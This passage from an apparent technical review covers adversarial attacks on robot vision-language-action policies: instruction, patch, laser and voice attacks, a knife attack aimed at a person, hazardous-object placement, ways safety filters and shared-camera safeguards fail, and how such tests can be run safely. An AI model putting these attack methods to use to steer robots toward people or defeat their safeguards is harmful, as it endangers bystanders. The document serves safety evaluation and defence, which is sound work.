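In 2010, Haddadin and colleagues studied soft-tissue injury experimentally, using a robot arm with knives and other sharp tools. We could judge the severity of an attack much better from measurements like these than from a report that a knife approached someone. But the results wouldn't automatically apply to another setup, because the depth of a wound depends on the blade, the speed, the mass behind it, the person's clothing and the part of the body. A general test of a robot's maximum force wouldn't be enough to determine the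 severity either.

A robot holding a knife therefore has to stop before the blade touches anyone. *Toward safe separation distance monitoring from RGB-D sensors in human-robot interaction* (2018) describes a method that could help, tested on a small humanoid robot called Nao. A depth camera tracked points on the person's body, and the system could set a different minimum distance for each pair of robot part and body part. In the basic scenario, the robot had to stop when its hand came within 26 centimetres of the person's wrist or 21 centimetres of their nose. Another scenario emulated a sharp tool in the robot's hand. This method would let a designer require more space around a blade than around an empty gripper.

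The simplest solution is often to redesign the task. If the robot only had to drop the apple into an enclosed slicer, an attacker with full control of the policy would still have no exposed blade to aim at anyone.

### When the safeguard is missing or wrong

A security researcher can reply that these arguments apply to a well-protected machine, and that attackers will look for a less protected one. Some robots have no separation monitoring. A small business or a home user may buy an arm that is safe with an empty gripper, install a publicly available policy on it and give it a knife. For that robot, it may be reasonable to treat the policy's error as the machine's error.

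Safeguards can also have the wrong settings. The 2025 standard includes requirements for setting the tool centre point, the point on the tool that the robot uses to calculate its position and speed. If someone mounts a 20-centimetre knife but leaves this point at the gripper, the safety function can work as configured but monitor the gripper instead of the blade. A rule that keeps the gripper 20 centimetres from a person can then let the blade touch them. Turning the wrist at 90 degrees a second would also move the tip at about 30 centimetres a second while the gripper hardly moved.

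Shared sensors are a harder problem. If the system that detects people uses the same camera images as the policy, an attacker who alters those images may be able to disable that system too. A change that steers the policy won't necessarily hide a person from a different network, but the attacker could try to do both. A separate light curtain doesn't have this weakness, because altering the camera images has no effect on its beams.

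This is one reason engineers care so much about independence. Ding and colleagues fitted their humanoid with a laser-based system that stops it near obstacles, but they didn't count the system in their safety argument because they hadn't established its reliability or its independence. The system may still prevent accidents, but they can't use it to justify removing another safeguard.

The failure rates used in safety certification, such as 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, describe equipment faults and don't predict what an attacker will do. Someone who can change a safety setting doesn't need a switch to fail, which might otherwise take thousands of years. Memmesheimer and colleagues describe standard sensor tests that use objects covered in black material reflecting only 1.8% of the light, to represent dark corduroy trousers. These are demanding tests of ordinary detection, but they weren't designed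 to represent someone deliberately trying to deceive the sensor. The 2025 edition does include cybersecurity requirements, because a safe machine also has to resist tampering.

### Software filters are not safety-rated stops

Many research robots use a safety filter, a program between the policy and the motors that checks each command and changes it if the robot seems likely to hit something. These filters often come with mathematical guarantees, which can make them sound equivalent to a safety function.

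Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Not an Accident*, found failures in all seven filters they tested. The attacker gave the robot an extra task that looked legitimate, and did not break into its software or disturb its sensors. The robot could complete both tasks, but doing the extra one first left it in a position from which the filter could no longer protect it. The team reproduced one failure for each filter on a real Unitree G1. In the hardware case they describe in detail, the arm completed its original task without contact when it did only that task, but hit the obstacle when it did the extra task first. The run without the extra task serves as a control of a kind that the knife trial lacks.

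The filters failed because they plan only one step ahead. If the correction is too weak, the arm's momentum can carry it into the obstacle even after the filter has intervened, but the motors may be unable to deliver a stronger one. In one simulated case, strengthening the correction prevented the collision, but strengthening it further made the filter fail again.

The hardware tests used fixed obstacles and only the robot's upper body, and nobody was in its path. The attacker also knew the filter's settings and the layout of the scene. Bao and colleagues say they don't know how common such failures are. Their result is therefore good evidence that the weakness exists, but it can't be used to estimate how often a robot in use would hit someone.

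Ghosh, Sow and Zhang (2026), in *Adversarial Stress Testing of SPARK Humanoid Safety Filters*, simulated a G1 and added random errors or delays to the distances that its safety filters received, without changing the simulated world. One method, which treats obstacles as if they repelled the robot, had many more collisions at low and medium levels of error, while two others remained fairly stable. The repulsion method also spent more time in collision as the number of obstacles rose, from no time steps with 5 obstacles to 258 with 15 and 646 with 30. The filter with the fewest collisions at 15 obstacles was no longer the best at 30. These preliminary results come from one simulated task, and random errors are different from a deliberate attack, but they show that a filter's performance with perfect information can be a poor guide to its performance with a faulty sensor.

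Neither study shows that an attacker can defeat a safety-rated light curtain or power switch. A filter has to calculate a new movement for a complicated body, usually on an ordinary computer, while a rated stop has a much simpler job and uses hardware with known failure rates. But a certified light curtain doesn't make an uncertified filter more reliable.

Some machines combine the two. Ding and colleagues used a certified controller to send the stop command, but the G1's own computer, which isn't safety-rated, had to receive it and bring the robot to a balanced standstill. They interrupted communication 12 times, and the robot stopped each time without falling. Twelve successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%, by the same method that gave 31% for ten clean runs. The certified part may fail once in many thousands of years, but the complete stop can be no more reliable than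 the robot's response to the command.

### From attack to injury

An engineer can combine these considerations in a rough calculation. For one attempted attack, the chance of a serious injury is

P(injury) = P(access) × P(success) × P(safeguard fails) × P(person in reach) × P(serious harm).

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have already happened. The last one is the severity, expressed here as the chance that contact causes a serious injury. The table compares three versions of the same robot over a year, with at most one attempt. All the numbers are illustrative, including the use of 40% for success.

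| Step | No safeguard | Separate, rated safeguard | Safeguard using the policy's camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker gains access during the year | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| The attack sends the knife toward where people stand | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| The safeguard fails to stop it | 100% | 0.1% | 50% |
| A person is in reach and the knife touches them | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| The contact causes a serious injury | 50% | 50% | 50% |
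| Chance of serious injury per robot per year | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5 million | 1 in 10,000 |

With these numbers, a separate safeguard reduces the risk by a factor of 1,000. The uncertainty from having only ten knife trials matters much less. The confidence interval for the 40% figure runs from 12% to 74%, which puts the risk without a safeguard between about 1 in 17,000 and 1 in 2,700, a sixfold range. After the first few trials, an engineer might therefore learn more by testing the safeguard than by repeating the attack.

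But an attacker can change several of these numbers at once, so the calculation is misleading if its inputs describe an average day. Someone who waits until a person is standing next to the robot could raise the 10% to nearly 100%, which would make the risk nearly ten times as high in every column. A patch left in view can act many times in a year, and an attacker can choose a robot that has no separate safeguard.

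The knife trial helps estimate only how likely the attack is to send the knife toward someone. The team already had access to the recordings and had placed a person nearby. The paper reports no test of a safeguard, and no contact from which to judge how severe an injury would be.

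## Whether a replay or a simulation stands for a live attack

Because the knife trial by Huang and colleagues used recorded pictures, the policy could not steer back to the apple and the attack could not adjust its aim. A live attack on the same arm might have reached the person more or less often than 4 times in 10, depending on what kind of replay the team ran and how the policy responds to its own mistakes.

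### Three procedures called replay

The knife trial could have been a replay of stored commands or of altered pictures. Replaying stored commands preserves the motion, including its speed, path and the effect of the tool's weight, but loses everything that depends on a new picture.

When a replay feeds altered pictures to the policy, the policy runs while the arm moves, so the test includes its computing time. But a policy that also reads the joint sensors may get contradictory information. If the attack has pushed the arm 10 centimetres to the left, the joint sensors register the shift while the recording still shows the arm on its old path. A live camera would show the arm where it really is, so the replay causes this conflict, which could disturb the policy by itself.

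A team can also repeat the attack in a matching live scene. They restore the table layout, put the patch back or edit the live camera feed, and let the policy control the arm. The policy now gets full feedback from its actions, but the team needs more trials because no two runs are identical. The bowl may sit a centimetre to one side, or the light may have changed.

| | Stored commands | Altered recordings | Matched live scene |
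|---|---|---|---|
| Policy sees the result of its movements | No | Only through joint sensors, if it uses them | Yes |
| Policy's computing delay | Only if the team recorded the timing | Yes | Yes |
| Time needed to compute the attack | Left out | Left out | Included if the attack edits live pictures |
| Effect of a person who moves | None | None | Can change the commands and the attack's aim |
| Same motion every time | Yes, to within the arm's precision | Nearly | No |

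Computing time matters for attacks that edit each picture. If the editing takes 0.2 seconds and the arm moves at 25 centimetres a second, the arm will have moved 5 centimetres by the time the policy receives the altered picture. The edit was therefore computed for a position the arm has already left. A printed patch or a misspelt instruction avoids this problem because the attacker prepares it before the run.

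The person's movement matters more for the knife trial. Huang and colleagues report that their leader model, which updates the direction for every picture, works better than a fixed direction when the person's position changes, though they give no rate for that case. A replay can't test this claim because the model aimed at the person in the recording, wherever the real person was standing. The hardware trial therefore left out the situation the model was designed for.

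Even a live policy runs in open loop within each action chunk. *SilentDrift*, a study of hidden-trigger attacks on VLAs, points out that small errors in each command add up until the chunk ends. A chunk of eight commands sent at 20 per second lasts 0.4 seconds. If a replay and a live attack start from the same state with the same chunk, they are the same experiment for those 0.4 seconds. They can diverge once the live policy receives a new camera image.

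### Judging an attack on the wrong pictures

In June 2026, Puthumanaillam and colleagues made a formal argument against testing attacks on recordings, because a recording lacks the camera images that follow once an attack disturbs the arm. An attack that scores well on a recording has therefore been, in the paper's words, "evaluated on the wrong state distribution".

Imitation learning has the same difficulty. A policy trained only on good demonstrations never learns what to do after a mistake, because the demonstrators seldom made one. A standard remedy, called DAgger, lets the learner act, collects the situations it gets into, and adds the correct actions for them to the training data. Puthumanaillam and colleagues apply this idea to attacks:

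1. They run a candidate instruction and save the pictures from that run.
2. For each picture, they ask the same policy what it would do under the normal instruction and under a plain instruction to do the attacker's task.
3. They favour candidates whose actions are closer to the attacker's task.
4. They add the new pictures to the collection and search again.

In simulation tests of the policy π0.5 on one group of tasks, the full method found a working attack in 95.1% of cases. A search that scored candidates on a fixed set of pictures found one in 54.8%, and random small changes to the text worked in 11.7%. The fixed-picture search also needed 239 queries to the policy per success, compared with 42 for the full method.

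Relying on recordings clearly made attacks less effective, but more than half of those that did so still worked in closed loop. The size of the handicap is uncertain. A variant labelled as lacking only the added pictures reached 79.3%, but the table marks it as having the same ingredients as the fixed search. The added pictures account for 16 percentage points if this variant is the right comparison, or 40 if the fixed search is.

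These results concern attacks that a team tunes on recordings and then tests in closed loop. The knife replay uses recordings to evaluate the attack too, so it lacks the closed-loop test that exposed the failures here. If 45% of such attacks would fail in a live run, replaying stored commands would not show which ones.

### How small errors grow or shrink

Applied over K steps, starting with no gap, the error bound introduced earlier becomes

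δ(K) ≤ L·[ε(K−1) + α·ε(K−2) + … + αᴷ⁻¹·ε(0)].

As before, δ is the distance from a reference path, ε is the mismatch in the action at each step, L converts that mismatch into distance, and α is the growth factor. Calculating the bound requires measuring each mismatch at the state the attacked arm actually reaches. Recordings of normal runs don't include those states, so they aren't enough to calculate the bound.

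If L·ε is never more than some fixed amount e, the sum simplifies to

δ(K) ≤ e·(αᴷ − 1)/(α − 1),

or to e·K when α is exactly 1. Puthumanaillam and colleagues use a reference path that ends at the attacker's goal, so that a small gap means the attack works. The arithmetic is the same if the reference is the arm's normal path, and the gap is then the deviation that the attack has caused. With 1 millimetre of error per step, the limits are:

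| Growth factor | After 20 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 13 mm | 18 mm | 20 mm |
| 1 | 20 mm | 50 mm | 100 mm |
| 1.05 | 33 mm | 209 mm | 2.6 m |

The three cases are hard to tell apart after 20 steps but very different after 100. With a factor of 1.05, the first millimetre alone can grow to 125 millimetres by step 100, while with 0.95 it almost disappears. A step here is one round of looking and replanning. At 20 commands a second, 100 steps take 5 seconds if the policy replans after every command and 40 seconds if it replans after every eight.

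For an arm moving freely through the air, the growth factor depends mainly on the policy. Suppose an attack pushes the knife 1 millimetre toward a person at every step. If the policy corrects 5% of the drift at each step, the factor is 0.95 and the knife settles about 2 centimetres off course. If the policy adds 5% to the drift at each step, the factor is 1.05 and the drift keeps growing faster. A replay of stored movements has no feedback, so the pushes add up to 10 centimetres after 100 steps. The replay therefore represents a policy that neither corrects its errors nor makes them worse, and there is no particular reason to expect a live policy to behave like that.

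Feedback counteracts an attack if the policy still recognises its task and steers back to it. It can make things worse if the arm reaches a position unlike anything in the training data, because the policy then chooses poor actions that take the arm even further from that data. Feedback can also help the attacker. If an altered instruction makes the policy treat the plate as the bowl's destination, the policy will move the bowl there and correct for a knock along the way. In simulation, the altered instructions kept π0.5 close to the attacker's task for most of the run, including where that task and the original one required different movements.

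The published formula can't separate helpful feedback from harmful feedback. It sets

α = Lₛ + L·L*,

where Lₛ is how much of a gap the physics carries forward and L* is how sharply the reference controller changes its action when the state changes. Both are sizes, without a direction. For the free arm, Lₛ and L are 1, and a controller that removes 5% of the gap has the same L* (0.05) as one that adds 5%. The formula gives 1.05 for both. Its limit of 2.6 metres is correct in each case, but the controller that removes 5% would really end up 2 centimetres away. A UR3 can only reach half a metre in any direction, so a limit of 2.6 metres tells its owner nothing. The bound also assumes that small changes have small effects, and the paper notes that this can fail when the robot makes or breaks contact. A millimetre can decide whether a fingertip catches the rim of a bowl. The theory explains why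 a replay may be misleading, but finding out by how much takes a live experiment.

### Attacks that survived feedback

Puthumanaillam and colleagues ran their attack live on an SO-100, a small arm with five joints and a gripper. They trained three policies (π0.5, SmolVLA and GR00T-N1) on 20 tabletop tasks, with 50 demonstrations per task for each policy. They searched for altered instructions on the robot itself, running the most promising candidates and adding the pictures from those runs to the search. For each task and policy, they ran 15 trials with the normal instruction, 15 with a direct instruction to do the attacker's task and 15 with the altered instruction. The robots did the original task reliably under the normal instruction, but far less often under the altered one.

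Several details make this a fair live test. Between trials, an operator moved the objects up to about 3 centimetres and turned them up to 15 degrees, so the attack didn't depend on one exact arrangement. The control loop ran at 30 cycles a second, and the software that compensates for slow policies was the same in every condition. Someone judged each result from the final positions in two camera views, without seeing the history of the search. However, the team included only tasks where the robot could follow both the normal instruction and the attacker's, so the results may not carry over to tasks it does badly.

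This result shows that an attack can still work on a real arm that is responding to feedback. It is weaker evidence about the knife attack, which has to alter every picture and keep aiming at a person. Here, the altered instruction was fixed before each run, and the policy carried it out with skills it already had.

In September 2026, *Beyond Patch Removal* tested how much of an attack's effect feedback can correct after the attack stops. The study used a simulator to add a patch covering 5% of each picture given to a policy called OpenVLA-OFT, then removed the patch after a set time and let the policy carry on. That time was counted from when the patch first had a clear and lasting effect on the robot's actions.

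On long tasks, the policy still finished 77.9% of runs if the patch disappeared at that first moment. It finished 70.7% if the patch stayed for one more action chunk, 64.9% for two more, and 36.2% for five more, or two seconds. Runs without a patch all succeeded from the same points with the same time remaining.

The controls make this more than a demonstration that errors accumulate. The simulator restored each run to comparable moments after different kinds of disturbance:

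| Disturbance before the policy carried on | Finished the task after five chunks |
|---|---|
| Computed patch | 36.2% |
| Errors of the same size, always in one direction | 87.0% |
| Errors of the same size, in random directions | 89.9% |
| Patch of random content | 95.7% |

Large errors, steady errors and a blocked view therefore can't explain most of the damage. The gap between the computed patch and the steady errors was 51 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 38 to 62. The study doesn't identify the cause. No object left the workspace and every failed run timed out, so the patch seems to have put the robot in positions from which this policy made slow progress.

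If this also happens on real arms, feedback is a poor safeguard against an attack that has already run for two seconds, and the size of the disturbance in a recording is a poor guide to the live result, because disturbances of equal size had very different consequences in the study. But the study tested only one family of patches, on two groups of simulated tasks, with policies built on the same underlying model. It also measured whether the robot finished its task, so a run that failed to recover wasn't necessarily dangerous.

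Recordings were a handicap for designing attacks on instructions, but they seem to have been good enough for building a defence in the same study. The team trained the policy to resist patches either by pasting patches onto recorded pictures of normal runs or by using states that the attack had produced. When the trained policy took over after one chunk, with the patch still in view, it finished 48.7% of the long tasks with the first method and 47.4% with the second. Each trained version had only 26 test runs, so the team could have missed a modest difference.

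### The case for simulating first

These experiments would have been very difficult on hardware. To compare several disturbances fairly, the team had to return the robot and every object to exactly the same state, which nobody can do in a real kitchen. Even the simulator didn't do this correctly at first. Its standard snapshots left out the gripper's internal command, the last image the policy had seen and some details of the furniture, so two runs restored from the same snapshot could diverge at once. After the team added the missing information, a restored run reproduced the original exactly.

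Searching for attacks also takes many runs. The full search by Puthumanaillam and colleagues allows eight rounds of up to 16 runs each. At three minutes a run, one task could take more than six hours on a real arm, and the team had to use fewer runs on hardware. If the task involved a knife, each run would also risk an accident.

*RedVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searches for a place to add one hazardous object to the scene, without tampering with the camera pictures or the instruction. The method first uses normal simulated runs to find where the arm travels, grasps or moves back and forth, and puts the object in one of those places. If the robot avoids the object, the method moves it about a centimetre toward the relevant point on the arm's latest path and tries again, up to ten times. Each placement is based on where the policy actually moved the arm, so the search doesn't rely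 on out-of-date recordings. It also doesn't need access to the policy's internal numbers.

Across six policies, this produced the intended unsafe behaviour in 64.9% (OpenVLA) to 95.5% (π0.5) of simulated trials. In most of the unsafe runs, the policy still attempted the task, so it hadn't simply broken down. The success rate averaged 66.1% for dangers that needed one event to follow another, compared with over 95% for those that needed only a single event.

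Zhang and colleagues then tested the idea on a Franka arm with π0 and π0.5. The policies succeeded in more than 90% of trials on three ordinary tasks, such as putting a pear on a bowl. When the team laid a knife on the target object or stood cups along the arm's path, the robot picked up the knife or knocked over the cups in more than 80% of trials, with ten trials per task. This confirms that the policies don't reliably avoid such hazards on a real arm. But a knife lying on top of a pear is hard to avoid when reaching for the pear, and the real scenes weren't matched copies of the simulated ones. The similar percentages therefore don't show that the simulator can predict what will happen in a particular real scene.

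The best argument for simulating first is that researchers can reject bad ideas and find candidate dangers with little effort, then run only a few well-chosen tests on the real arm. This works only if the simulation doesn't lead them to discard the attacks that matter.

### Comparing a simulator with a real arm

Lu and colleagues provide the most useful comparison in *Phantom Menace*. They added interference to simulated runs to find damaging settings, then used those settings on a real arm. Their eight attacks include shining a laser into the camera, projecting a false image, disturbing the camera with electromagnetic signals, and playing ultrasound that a microphone picks up but people can't hear. They based the simulations of laser blinding, light projection and the two voice attacks on their own recordings of real interference, and the other four on earlier researchers' descriptions or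 the known physics.

The simulations covered four groups of household tasks. For the real test, the team put two cameras and a microphone on a Franka arm, trained the policies further on one hour of new demonstrations, and ran each combination of attack and policy ten times on a block pick-and-place task. In each cell below, the first figure is the average success rate over the four simulated groups, using the strongest setting where there was a choice, and the second is the number of successes on the real arm.

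| Attack | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0-fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77%, 5/10 | 97%, 8/10 | 94%, 10/10 | 86%, 10/10 |
| Laser blinding | 0%, 0/10 | 48%, 0/10 | 53%, 0/10 | 61%, 0/10 |
| Light projection | 39%, 0/10 | 93%, 1/10 | 91%, 1/10 | 84%, 0/10 |
| Electromagnetic colour stripes | 46%, 0/10 | 96%, 0/10 | 93%, 6/10 | 84%, 0/10 |
| Electromagnetic truncation | 2%, 0/10 | 66%, 0/10 | 76%, 0/10 | 76%, 0/10 |
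| Laser colour stripes | 6%, 0/10 | 83%, 0/10 | 76%, 3/10 | 78%, 0/10 |
| Ultrasound blur | 0%, 0/10 | 45%, 0/10 | 61%, 1/10 | 68%, 0/10 |
| Drowning out the voice command | 0%, 0/10 | 62%, 7/10 | 18%, 0/10 | 38%, 3/10 |
| Adding a false voice command | 47%, 3/10 | 2%, 0/10 | 78%, 9/10 | 86%, 9/10 |

Lu and colleagues report "strong alignment" between the simulated and hardware results, which is a fair description of the voice attacks. All eight hardware results are within 19 percentage points of the simulated average, about as close as one could expect with ten trials. A false command severely impaired OpenVLA-OFT in both settings and barely affected π0-fast in either.

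Under the camera attacks, however, the robots succeeded in 59% of simulated runs on average but in only 12 of 240 real ones (5%). Light projection hardly affected π0-fast in simulation, where the policy's success rate stayed between 59% and 98% across all tasks and settings. On the real arm, the same policy succeeded in all 10 trials without the attack and in none of the 10 with it. Even if the true success rate were 59%, the lowest in simulation, ten failures in a row would happen by chance only about once in 7,500 experiments.

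The simulation results were also wrong about which policies were robust. The paper describes π0 and π0-fast as substantially resilient to visual attacks, but on the real arm π0-fast failed all 60 of its runs under camera attacks. So did OpenVLA, the most fragile policy in simulation. A team that relied on the simulator might have chosen π0-fast for its robustness and seen no need to protect it from projected light.

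The difference between voice and camera attacks may come from the form in which each reaches the policy. Speech-recognition software turns a false command into words, which are the same in a simulator as in a laboratory. For the camera attacks, the team recorded projected patterns against a white background and blended them into simulated pictures. But a real projector also lights the arm and the block, and the camera may adjust its exposure in response.

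But the simulator may not be the only cause. The real task differed from the simulated one, and one hour of new training in a single setting may have left the policies dependent on that setting's normal appearance. A policy can succeed in all ten ordinary trials and still be very sensitive to a change of lighting. Because the comparison changes the task, the training and the physics at once, it can't separate these explanations. To do that, the team could have built a simulated copy of the block task and attacked the newly trained policies there.

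By contrast, simulation has overstated the effect of printed patches. The patches by Wang and colleagues caused up to 100% task failure in simulation and about 43% on a real arm. Printing and glare weaken a pattern, while a real laser or projector may disturb more of the picture than its simulated version does. Because the error can go either way, no general correction can turn a simulated rate into a real one. The same problem affects tests of defences. Lu and colleagues trained the policies on simulated attacks and improved some of OpenVLA's success rates by around 60 percentage points, but report those gains only in simulation, where the camera attacks were much milder than the real ones.

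### What a replay can establish

Replaying stored commands is a good test of the arm because it shows whether the arm's own controller accepts the commands, how fast the blade moves and whether the joints shake or stall. The motion is the same every time, so an engineer can also use a replay to check a safety function repeatedly against one dangerous movement.

Replaying recorded commands on a real arm tells us less about the attack than a live trial would, because a computer can closely calculate the knife's path from the commands and the starting position without moving the arm. If the knife trial was a replay of this kind, its result was mostly settled when the policy processed the altered pictures, before the arm moved. A replay of altered pictures tests slightly more, because the policy runs at its real speed, but it still can't show what a live policy would do after going off course.

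The way to find out how well replay predicts a live attack is to run both in the same scenes. A laboratory could adapt the earlier experiment with a dummy and a soft replica of the knife, running the arm four times in each of the 40 scenes:

1. **An ordinary live run.** This is the benign control, and it also supplies the recording.
2. **A replay.** The team computes the attack on that recording and sends the stored commands to the arm.
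3. **Two live attacks.** The team applies the same method, with the same limit on changes to the picture, to live camera images.

The ordinary run has to come first, and the other three can follow in random order. At three minutes each, the 160 runs would take eight hours on the arm. If the attack can't keep up with the camera, that is also a result, because it means the replay hid a practical obstacle.

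Validating the replay requires agreement scene by scene as well as similar overall rates. Suppose the knife approaches the dummy in 16 of the 40 replays and in 16 of the first live attacks. If the two sets of results were unrelated, they would still match in about 21 scenes by chance. A match in 34 scenes would be much stronger evidence that the replay identifies the dangerous ones. The second live attack shows how much agreement to expect. If two live attacks agree in only 30 scenes, a replay that agrees with one of them in 29 is almost as informative as another live run.

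The team could also track the tip of the replica. Unlike a count, the distance between its replayed and live paths would show when they diverge, and so how long the replay remains reliable. In half of the scenes, the team could also slide the dummy 30 centimetres to one side one second into each run. The replay will head for the dummy's old position. If the live arm does the same, neither the policy nor the attack is responding to the dummy's movement, and the replay represents the live attack well. The replay understates the danger if the live arm follows the dummy, and overstates it if the arm goes back to the apple.

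With those pairs, the laboratory could calculate the knife's path for hundreds more recordings and use the live runs to correct the result, as Badithela and colleagues correct a simulator. The correction would apply only to the policy, arm and kind of scene tested.

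## Running the test safely, and arguing that it is safe

A team that repeats the knife test wants the arm to move dangerously, so protection has to come from the choice of tool, the layout of the room and the limits on the arm rather than from the policy. The most important choice is whether to use a real blade or a real person at all.

### What a dummy and a foam knife would lose

One argument for testing with real people and real knives is that the policy acts on camera images, so substitutes may change its behavior. A dummy doesn't shift its weight or pull its hand away, and a network trained on pictures of people may not treat it as a person. A foam knife reflects light differently from a steel one. A video of a steel blade moving toward a colleague may also persuade a company that would dismiss the same video with a foam blade.

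How much these differences matter depends on what the policy receives as input during the test. In either kind of replay the knife trial may have used, the person's presence couldn't change the arm's path, so the "nearby human" added risk but almost no evidence. A replica with the same length and weight as the knife would have put the same load on the arm.

The objection is stronger when a live policy controls the arm, but a team can check it without putting anyone in danger. The team moves the arm to a pose taken from a recording and locks the brakes before a person walks into view. It records the policy's command, swaps in the dummy and the replica, and records the command again. If the two commands barely differ across a few dozen poses, the dummy is a fair substitute in those scenes. The check can't show whether small differences would add up over a whole run.

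Tests with harmless substitutes have already produced convincing results. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether VLAs carry out hazardous instructions without any adversarial perturbation. Its trials on a Franka arm used a soft mannequin as the baby, an unlit cigarette, and a power strip disconnected from the mains. A low-voltage contact sensor fitted to the strip could register a dangerous insertion without giving a shock. The arm completed the forbidden handover to the mannequin in 82% of 100 trials.

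Chen and colleagues argue, plausibly, that these substitutes preserve everything that drives the policy's behaviour, but they report no test of this. A policy that recognized the mannequin as a doll could reasonably hand it something sharp, so testing with a mannequin might make a safe policy look unsafe.

*Jailbreaking Embodied LLMs via Action-level Manipulation* (2026) avoids this problem because its robot follows instructions from a language model that works from written descriptions. The experimenters replaced the person with a toy and the toxic liquid with water, but left the descriptions unchanged. ACT, the policy in the knife trial, works directly from images, so experimenters can't relabel a dummy for it this way.

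Replacing the real blade and the real person with a foam knife and a dummy does lose some evidence. The foam knife can't show how deep a cut would be, and the dummy can't show whether someone would notice the arm and step back. Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026) caution in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* that results from such stand-ins are not evidence of human injury. But neither question requires an attack to answer. An engineer can measure cuts by driving a steel blade into artificial tissue along a programmed path, with nobody in the room.

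A substitute can also provide evidence that would be unsafe to collect from a real person. To test whether a robot spreads contamination, Tsai and colleagues suggest using washable paint and replaceable white fabric, so that experimenters can measure the stain. Paint on the edge of a foam knife would show where the knife touched the dummy.

### What a safety case contains

A safety case is a document that explains why a test is safe enough to run. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) uses a common definition, a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. A safety case therefore needs a claim, evidence for it, an argument connecting the two, and a stated setting. A folder of certificates isn't enough, because the reader still has to work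 out what they prove. The case also applies only to the setting it describes, so one made for a foam knife in a locked laboratory doesn't cover a steel knife, even if it is fitted only briefly.

The AMLAS method builds such a case for a machine-learning component in six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage produces a piece of the written argument, and the team may have to return to an earlier stage if it finds a problem later. In one of the guide's examples, a car has to identify pedestrians at a crossing from 50 metres away. The team turns this into a testable requirement that the box the network draws around a pedestrian must be no more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that fits. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the method to a pedestrian emergency-braking system and counts 34 pieces of safety evidence from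 the process.

AMLAS doesn't fit an attack test neatly, because it helps a team show that a learned component meets its safety requirements, whereas an attack team is trying to make the component fail. Hawkins and colleagues note that a system can rely less on its learned component if non-learned parts provide a backup. An attack team can go further and give the policy no safety requirement at all, in line with the machine-safety engineers' assumption that the policy may output anything. The safety argument then doesn't depend on the attack success rate.

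The guide also covers only the learned component, and mainly components trained on labelled examples. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts the guide to systems that learn by trial and error, but leaves a demonstration on a physical robot to future work. *Collaborative Artificial Intelligence Needs Stronger Assurances Driven by Risks* (2021) is closer to the knife test because its example is an arm that works beside a person. It proposes that when the robot breaks a requirement, the team should use the collected evidence to trace the cause, such as a feature of the room that made the vision network misclassify something. In an attack test, the team should also do this after a near miss, and revise the case before the next run.

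### A case for replaying stored commands

In the experiment with a dummy described earlier, a team replays 120 stored command files. The arm has a half-metre reach, holds a 20-centimetre foam knife and is bolted to a table in a locked room. The main safety claim is that running these files in this room exposes people to no more risk than ordinary programmed work with the same arm and an empty gripper. Hawkins and colleagues list comparison with an existing system as one way to set an acceptable level of risk, alongside published standards and the judgement of people who know the setting.

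The general standard for assessing the risks of machinery is ISO 12100:2010, which Memmesheimer and colleagues list among the standards relevant to robots. It sets the order of protective measures: first remove the hazard by design, then guard against what remains, and finally rely on warnings and instructions. Here, this means choosing a foam blade first, then designing the barrier, then training the operator.

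| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would defeat it | Does it hold for a live attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool can't cut anyone | Inspection of the foam knife before each session | Someone fits a real blade | Yes |
| Nobody is within reach while the arm moves | A barrier whose gate stops the arm, tested daily | Someone reaches over it to move the apple | Yes |
| The arm follows a path the team has checked | A computed preview that matches a run without the tool | The wrong file or starting pose | No |
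| The arm can't exceed its speed or leave its zone | Limits in the arm's own controller, tested with commands that try to break them | Limits set for the gripper and not the knife tip | Yes |
| The arm stops when told to | Stopping distance measured with the tool fitted | A heavier tool or a higher speed | Yes |
| Nobody else can command the arm | A network with no outside connection | A laptop that is also on the building's Wi-Fi | Yes |

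The claim about the path applies only to stored commands. A program starts from the arm's initial pose, adds the commands one at a time, and works out where the tip of the knife will be after each. If the arm receives 20 commands a second and the speed limit is 25 centimetres a second, the tip may move at most 1.25 centimetres between commands. The program rejects any file that breaks this limit or takes the tip, elbow or wrist outside the permitted zone. It must also check each joint's speed, because an arm near full stretch may have to turn a joint quickly to move the tip a short way.

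The preview is accurate only if the arm starts from the position assumed in the preview. Huang and colleagues used commands that specify a change from the current position, so if the arm starts 5 centimetres too far to the left, the whole path shifts 5 centimetres to the left. The control software should therefore block the run unless the arm is in the expected pose.

The team then runs each file in stages: first in a simulator, then on the arm with an empty gripper at quarter speed, then at the intended speed, then with the foam knife, and finally with the dummy in place. After each stage on the arm, the team compares the recorded joint positions with the preview and investigates any difference of more than, say, a centimetre before going on.

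A live attack removes this assurance, because the next command depends on a picture that the camera hasn't taken yet. Every run is new, so a harmless rehearsal doesn't show that the next run will be harmless. Safety then depends entirely on the barrier and the limits on speed and position. Tsai and colleagues' own safety argument holds only if a faulty task component cannot bypass the safety mechanism. A laboratory breaks that condition if the computer that runs the attacked policy can also change the arm's speed limit.

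### What each precaution is for

**The exclusion zone** protects people from unpredicted movements. With the timings used earlier, the separation formula puts the boundary about 1.4 metres from the base of this arm, before allowances for sensor error. The zone also has to cover dropped tools. A tool released half a metre above the floor lands about 8 centimetres farther on if the gripper is moving sideways at 25 centimetres a second, and 32 centimetres farther on at one metre a second. If the arm is mounted on a mobile base, as Huang and colleagues' was, the danger zone moves whenever the base rolls, so the team should disconnect the wheel motors.

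People are most exposed between runs. In an experiment with 120 runs, someone has to walk up to the arm about 120 times to reset the apple and the dummy. The arm should be unable to start until that person has left and closed the gate.

Reduced speed gives people and sensors more time to react. ISO 10218-1, the part of the industrial standard that covers the robot itself, limits reduced-speed manual operation to 25 centimetres a second. That limit is meant for trained staff guiding the arm with a handheld control, and it doesn't make an exposed blade safe.

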